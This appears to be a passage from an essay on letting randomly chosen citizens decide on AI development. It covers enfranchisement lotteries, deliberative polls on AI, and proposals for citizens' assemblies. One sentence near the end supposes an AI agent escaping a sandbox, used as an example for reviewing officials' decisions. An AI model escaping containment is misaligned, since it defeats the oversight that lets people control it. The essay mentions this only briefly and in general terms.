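AI could be a hard case even in a country with good institutions, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own safeguards and employs many of the people who could explain it. A fair-minded civil servant might write a slanted briefing by relying on what the developer provided. Some protections are fairly inexpensive. The law could let critics and supporters of the request each choose half the presenters, and the organisers could broadcast the sessions so that outside researchers could point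 out mistakes before the vote. Evaluators could also tell voters whether the developer had withheld anything important, as METR did for readers of its second review of Anthropic. None of these protections would supply evidence that nobody had thought to collect.

Bribery is a simpler danger. López-Guerra notes that each vote counts for far more in a small electorate, so it is worth paying more for. If 520 of 1,000 voters planned to vote against a developer, it would need to change 21 votes to win. With the same split among 100 million voters, it would need to change about 2 million. The blogger who discussed his 2011 paper suggests isolating the chosen voters during the campaign. This would be easier if the campaign lasted a week rather than a whole election season.

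### A draw that nobody can recount

López-Guerra's own main worry in 2011 was that the losing side would say the draw had been rigged. Officials can't recount a lottery the way they recount ballots. They could hold a second draw, but the losers could challenge it on the same grounds.

He compares the lottery with the American draft for the Vietnam War, in which men born in certain months were more likely to be called up. A court let the result stand because the bias was accidental and had nothing to do with the purpose of the draft. An enfranchisement lottery would have to be stricter, since any bias in the sample could change the result of the vote. Officials could publish a numbered list of citizens and a selection program, then draw numbered balls in public to start it. Any programmer could check the selection, but everyone else would have to trust those who did.

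The danger is greatest when the trained voters disagree with the public. Suppose polls show that most people want the new medicines, but the 1,000 voters refuse permission after hearing about the safeguards. The training might have worked as intended, but the result would look just like fraud. The blogger thinks López-Guerra exaggerates the risk of unrest, since Americans accepted George W. Bush as president in 2000 even though more people had voted for his opponent. López-Guerra agrees that a country such as Sweden could probably cope.

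In the same discussion, López-Guerra also proposed a "nomination lottery", in which the trained sample would choose the candidates and then everyone would vote. For AI, the sample could spend a week interviewing people who wanted to sit on the licensing body and put six of them on the ballot. Citizens would keep their votes, and the losers could demand a recount of the final stage. López-Guerra said this possibility was the reason he preferred universal suffrage on balance. The nomination lottery's weakness for the running decision is that the trained citizens would never vote on the request itself.

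### Equality, dignity and taking part

Some philosophers value democracy because it lets citizens relate to one another as equals. To argue that an enfranchisement lottery is compatible with this, López-Guerra imagines a country that picks random people to live as billionaires for 24 hours. Nobody would treat these people as a superior class, because they return to ordinary life the next day and anyone could be next. Voters chosen by lottery differ in that their decisions have lasting effects. But if they boasted of having shaped the country, a neighbour could reply that someone else might just as well have been chosen, and that the neighbour might be chosen next time.

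The second half of that reply is weaker for AI. If 1,000 people out of 100 million decide each request and there is one request a year, each person has about a 0.06 per cent chance of serving in 60 years. A catastrophe could also mean there is no later lottery. The first half still holds, because everyone has the same chance of selection and nobody claims the winners are wiser.

*参政権くじ引き制はエピストクラシーか* ("Is the enfranchisement lottery epistocracy?"; Yamaguchi 2023) answers a more precise version of the complaint. The philosopher Yusuke Fukuya argues that equality requires everyone to have the same influence over who holds office. Choosing legislators by lot meets this condition because no one has any influence, but choosing voters by lot does not. Akito Yamaguchi replies that the French Senate also fails the condition, since an electoral college chooses the senators, and few people think this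 makes France an unequal society.

Another argument is about dignity. A state that counts votes equally recognises each citizen as capable of sound political judgement. López-Guerra says the lottery respects that capacity because it treats everyone as able to learn. Even a reincarnated John Stuart Mill would have to attend the training if he didn't know the options. An AI safety researcher might be insulted by a week of lessons, but López-Guerra compares the training to a trial, where no juror knows enough to reach a verdict before hearing the evidence. The comparison fits the developer's request well because few people outside the company would have seen the test results.

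Defenders of mass participation say that an election in which everyone can vote makes the equal authority of citizens visible. López-Guerra thinks they assume, rather than prove, that a political system should be built around that kind of authority. Mill believed that people with nothing to do for their country would stop caring about it. López-Guerra knows of no evidence for this and suspects that people without a guaranteed vote might protest and organise more. He concedes that the lottery leaves citizens with less political liberty, but thinks they can bear the loss if they keep freedom of speech, association and protest.

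Filimon Peonidis objects in *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* that the scheme is incompatible with rule by the people, if "the people" means equally valuable citizens who all take a full part in governing themselves. López-Guerra could accept this and ask why it matters, as he does with mass participation. That is a fair challenge to someone who relies only on the word "democracy", but Peonidis's ideal has some appeal of its own, because people who would live with the risk of catastrophe might reasonably want more than an equal chance of getting a vote on it.

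The objection is much stronger when a lottery replaces an election than when it adds to one. Vandamme (2024), in *Democracy without elections and the value of political parties*, observes that many objections to sortition fail if elections remain at the centre of the system. Citizens don't currently vote on training requests, so nobody would lose a vote if an elected legislature asked 1,000 of them to decide one and kept the power to change the law afterwards.

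### Is it epistocracy at all?

Yamaguchi thinks Brennan and others were wrong to count the lottery as epistocracy. In his view, an epistocracy has to identify knowledgeable people, by an exam or other test, and give them more power because of the result. The lottery doesn't test anyone. A country that gave every voter the same training would still have universal suffrage, and hardly anyone would call that epistocracy. The lottery differs from that system mainly in being cheaper.

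López-Guerra's own descriptions helped cause the confusion. In 2011 he called the lottery a democratic alternative to universal suffrage, but in his 2014 book he called it aristocratic, because it "breeds" the most competent voters whereas other schemes screen for them. Yamaguchi has the better argument if epistocracy means giving power to people whom the state has judged to know more, because the lottery's organisers hope that the trained voters know more but don't check whether they do.

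Brennan later described a version in which pre-voters must pass the training as well as attend it. That would make the scheme an epistocracy, and Yamaguchi points out that it would bring back the old objections. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 pre-voters have no degree, and a quarter of them fail, compared with a tenth of the graduates. People without degrees would then make up 56 per cent of the voters instead of 60. The examiners would also have the difficult task of deciding which facts about AI count.

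### The lottery against the exam

The lottery's one clear advantage in accuracy over an exam is that it avoids selection bias. If some hidden trait makes people who study AI worse judges of it, an exam will favour people with that trait, while a random sample will have the same mix of traits as the public and still benefit from the training. If there is no such trait, the lottery could match the exam only if its training worked perfectly, because people who pass the exam already know the material. The lottery is therefore the safer choice when nobody knows how people who study AI differ from everyone else.

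An exam and a lottery are more evenly matched in resisting capture than López-Guerra suggests. An agency can write exam questions years before a developer makes a request, but the briefing for a lottery's voters has to address that particular request, so it is written when everyone knows who would gain from slanting it. Bribing 21 voters is also much easier than bribing the millions who might pass an exam. However, people who pass an exam become a group with an interest in keeping it, and could resist changes to a biased one for decades, whereas voters chosen by lot have no such interest once their service ends.

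The lottery does best on acceptability because it excludes citizens by chance, without ranking them. When a citizen who fails an exam asks Estlund's question, "why them and not me?", the state has to answer that the others are better judges. Yamaguchi notes that Estlund himself sees nothing especially offensive or undemocratic in letting only a random sample vote.

The organisers still have to claim that the training improves people's judgement. Few reasonable citizens would deny that hearing the evidence helps people judge a trial or choose between tax plans. On AI catastrophe, however, a citizen could reasonably object that the briefing left out the best argument or drew its specialists from the wrong field. That objection would apply less if participants voted on how much risk to accept, but the same citizen could still object to the specialists who estimate whether an AI training run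 exceeds the limit they set.

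## What happens when randomly chosen citizens deliberate on AI?

An enfranchisement lottery on AI is still a proposal, but several organisers have briefed randomly chosen citizens about AI and asked what they think. Some of these events are citizens' assemblies, in which participants hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Others are deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that the organisers of these polls survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again.

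Both methods are close to the competence-building process in López-Guerra's scheme, so they offer some evidence about whether it would work. That evidence is indirect because the main events on AI were only advisory and dealt with matters such as chatbots, jobs and privacy. Their organizers did not ask a random sample whether a developer's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

### Four days in Lausanne

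In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, discussing what should be done about AI. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers recruited them from 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office drew at random. Everyone on the list received a questionnaire and an invitation. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to attend all four days. The organisers then drew 40 of them at random, adjusting each volunteer's chances to get a balance of ages, sexes, education levels and political views.

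Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, gave the main introduction to how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of parliament spoke about regulation and digital sovereignty, and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ joined Salathé for a second round of talks. Nobody gave the citizens a specific question to answer. They picked out eight groups of issues, cut these to five, and spent the last day writing and voting on proposals.

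Their 20 proposals included a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and a task force against cybercrime. None was mainly about losing control of AI, although 63 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members came closest in the preamble, where they asked for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions autonomously.

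The published programme lists no session on loss of control, which may be why the topic didn't come up more. Or the members may have thought about it and cared more about jobs. Either way, a legislature that wanted citizens' views on catastrophe would have to ask for them, because a group that sets its own agenda might never discuss it.

The members also proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and gave as examples EPFL itself and Apertus, an AI model that EPFL researchers helped to build. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right, since 57 per cent of the people surveyed beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. But participants' ratings are weak evidence that a briefing was fair, because even people who can tell when a facilitator keeps interrupting one side can't easily notice an argument that nobody mentioned.

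No authority had to respond to the proposals. According to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, the organisers intend the proposals to inform debate, and Salathé would like to extend the process to the rest of Switzerland.

### Advising the companies

The largest deliberations on AI have been run for companies. In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals, such as whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations or be available for romantic relationships. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. Participants talked by video on a platform that managed the speaking queue and prompted people who hadn't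 spoken. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys without deliberating.

Participants in all four countries came away with a better opinion of AI:

| Share who thought AI has a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

A later poll came closer to the question of acceptable risk. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberation for six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, about AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent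 completes an action.

Participants could weigh a benefit against a risk and attach sensible conditions. But users who approve each payment are mainly protecting themselves, and can usually recover from a mistake. The companies also promised little in return. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, said the results underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already her company's priorities.

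Other deliberations have dealt with proposed laws. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed Colorado's rules for algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing.

### What people learn

López-Guerra's scheme depends on the training making people more competent. *DeliberationBench* cites studies by Fishkin and others that found measurable gains in knowledge among participants in deliberative polls. These gains partly answer Brennan's doubts, because they suggest that ordinary people do take in information at such events.

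The clearest sign of learning about AI in Meta's poll is increased agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, which few experts would dispute. Agreement rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, but by only 2.9 in Brazil and 3.9 in Germany. In Spain, agreement with the much more doubtful claim that chatbots will make people feel less lonely also rose by 10.6 points, so Spanish participants may simply have become more willing to agree with statements about chatbots. Even if everyone had learned about biased data, they would still have little idea whether safeguards would hold in a system more capable than today's.

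Researchers have measured changes in attitude more often than changes in judgement. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page summarises an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, who compared participants in a deliberative poll on AI in public decisions with a control group. Participants became more supportive of using AI after they learned about specific cases. The comparison makes it fairly likely that the event caused the change, but it can't separate the effect of the information from that of the discussion, or show whether the extra support was justified.

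The Swiss members also left with a more favourable view of AI. Kestin and Soares found that the audience at the Harvard event on existential risk instead became more worried, and more confident in their estimates. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between worry and confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs on what they had heard, but a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern.

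These results are compatible, since someone can like chatbots and fear superintelligence. They also fit Somin's worry about slanted briefings. The 1,000 voters who ruled on a developer's request might approve it after a week learning about new medicines and refuse it after a week learning about loss of control, even if both briefings were accurate.

A better test would ask participants and a control group to forecast smaller AI incidents before and after the training. Suppose such incidents happen 10 per cent of the time, and the average participant's forecast is 30 per cent before the training and 20 per cent after it. The avoidable part of that participant's Brier score would fall from (0.3 − 0.1)², or 0.04, to (0.2 − 0.1)², or 0.01. This would be evidence of better judgement, at least about smaller incidents.

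### The people who said no

Only about 2.5 per cent of the people on the Swiss list volunteered for the assembly. EPFL suggests that short deadlines kept the response to the questionnaire low, and that the technical subject may have put off people who didn't feel familiar with AI. If it did, the people a competence-building process is most meant to help were the least likely to take part.

The organisers published enough detail to show how the volunteers differed from everyone who answered the questionnaire, and how far the weighted draw corrected this:

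| | Answered questionnaire (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| From the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| On the political left (0–3 out of 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| On the political right (8–10 out of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The draw overcorrected the surplus of graduates and only partly corrected the shortage of people on the right. These differences are modest, and with 40 members, a few refusals could explain some of them. More importantly, the comparison leaves out views on AI. The organisers had asked all 734 people about their hopes and fears, so they could check whether the volunteers were unusually worried or enthusiastic. They could learn much less about the roughly 6,300 people who never replied.

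Meta's poll started from a less random group, because the polling company YouGov recruits people who have chosen to join its panels. It interviewed 16,344 of them, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 people, and 1,545 came. Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative, partly because their opinions beforehand were close to those of the control group. But people in the control group had also said they were interested, so the comparison can't show that either group resembled the two-thirds who had said no. It is still a good check that the two groups started out alike, which matters for measuring the effect of deliberation.

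The organisers also weighted the results by age, gender and education. Like the lottery, this weighting can't correct for worried people being keener to take part. That would matter much more in a deliberation about catastrophe than in one about chatbots.

Some events called assemblies don't select people at random. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in 2026 of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI for the United Kingdom. That may be a good idea, but the recommendation shows what people already involved in the subject want and can't be taken as the view of the public.

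### From advice to power

A deliberative poll in South Korea came much closer to making a decision about a dangerous technology. In 2017, a panel of citizens considered whether the country should finish building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that, among people who took a side, 57.0 per cent wanted to finish the reactors at first, 59.3 per cent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session. The government had said it would respect the outcome, and construction went ahead.

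An ordinary survey would have pointed to the same answer as three days of deliberation, so training a sample of citizens won't always change the decision. The deliberation may still have been useful, because individuals may have changed their minds in both directions, and the losing side may have found the result easier to accept. The panel could also draw on decades of experience with reactors, including several accidents, but no comparable record exists for superintelligence.

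The government could have rejected the Korean panel's answer, and the companies and authorities that received the results on AI were even freer to ignore them. These panels do show that ordinary people will turn up, listen and produce usable recommendations. In Switzerland, 39 of the 40 members filled in the final questionnaire, and they rated members' respect for one another at 10.1 out of 11.

The Swiss deliberation is much weaker evidence about how the same people would behave if they had the final say. No developer stood to lose billions if a few members changed their minds, so nobody had much reason to lobby or bribe them. The members could also ask for more money for AI research, sports clubs, theatre and retraining without saying what the government should cut. A vote on a training run would force them to give up either the safety of waiting or the benefits of the new system.

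Power might also make assembly members pay closer attention, as Somin expects of small electorates. It would change who volunteers, probably by attracting more people with strong views. A legislature could test the effects of power by first giving assemblies the final say over smaller matters, such as whether a city's hospitals should adopt a particular AI system, and seeing whether the losing side accepts the result.

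### An assembly for the whole world

The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants randomly chosen citizens to have a say in AI worldwide. She made the case in 2023 with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a plan with three tiers:

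1. AI models ask hundreds of millions of their users what AI should and should never do, and produce a first draft of a global constitution for AI within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a global citizens' assembly then approves, changes or replaces the draft.

Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users may not represent humanity and the models' own values can be more extreme than those of any society. It would at least rely on real people rather than simulated ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested AI agents built from the survey answers of participants in the Korean poll, and the agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

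The final document would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but a government or company that ignored it would damage its reputation and might lose access to joint safety research or chips.

In September, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) applied the idea to the speed of AI development. Landemore and Tang note that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want a slower pace, but each company fears its rivals, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. The hunters would all prefer the stag, but one who stops trusting the others to stay will settle for the hare.

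Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company and racing on is worth 4, while a company that slows down when any rival races gets nothing. Slowing down is then the better choice if the chance that every rival will also slow down is above 40 per cent. With four rivals who decide independently, a company would need to be about 80 per cent sure that each one will slow down, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41.

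Landemore and Tang think verification and a witness whom all sides believe could create this confidence. They argue that evaluators who are invited by the companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. A citizens' assembly that represented humanity and was independent of companies and governments could do better.

This works only if the companies are in a stag hunt. Suppose instead that a company would gain 12 by racing ahead while everyone else waits, but would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Joining the slowdown is worth 10. If the company puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent, racing alone is worth 12 − 3, or 9, so it would rather join the slowdown. If it puts the chance at 0.38 per cent, racing alone is worth about 11.6, and it would race even if a witness assured it that its rivals had stopped. A penalty worth more than about 1.6, such as losing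 access to chips, could change that. Whether assurance is enough therefore depends partly on how likely each company thinks catastrophe is, and the experts can't settle how likely it is.

The assembly would also depend on evaluators, because its members couldn't inspect an AI system themselves. It could still help by choosing the evaluators and thresholds so that the companies don't. Its membership might be harder to agree on. If 1,000 members matched the world's population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. The American government might not trust that body to limit American companies, and some Chinese members might be afraid to contradict their government. In September 2026, the campaign Citizens' Track on AI was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies on AI, so a global assembly with this authority is probably a long way off.

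### What to ask the citizens

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues for a more limited role. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because these questions call for reflection more than speed. They are badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, because that requires specialised knowledge and a quick answer, and the details might be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials should act within limits an assembly has already set, and an assembly could later review whether they did.

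This fits the evidence from the deliberations on AI, which shows that people form considered preferences but not that they get better at estimating risk. An opinion poll would be a poor substitute for deliberation. Introducing an October interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) notes that public demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge different proposals. Someone who answers a survey in ten seconds has probably never thought about whether 1 per cent or 5 per cent is a tolerable chance of catastrophe.

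Reviewing officials' conduct may be harder than Xiyue suggests. To decide whether officials acted properly after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, citizens would need to know what the officials could have detected at the time, which is partly a technical question. They might also judge a reckless decision kindly because it happened to turn out well.

Landemore and Tang want citizens to set the pace of AI development, but that decision doesn't fit neatly on either side of Xiyue's division. Suppose Anna thinks a year's delay is as bad as a halt. She would wait if the delay cut the risk from 3 to 1 per cent, but not if it cut the risk only to 2.5 per cent, because that reduction is below her threshold of one percentage point. Her values are the same in both cases, but the right pace for her depends on how much safer a year of research would make the system.

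Under values-only voting, citizens would decide how large a reduction in risk justifies a year's delay, and specialists would estimate how much the delay would reduce risk. An assembly that set the pace of AI development directly would have to make that estimate itself or choose which specialists to believe.
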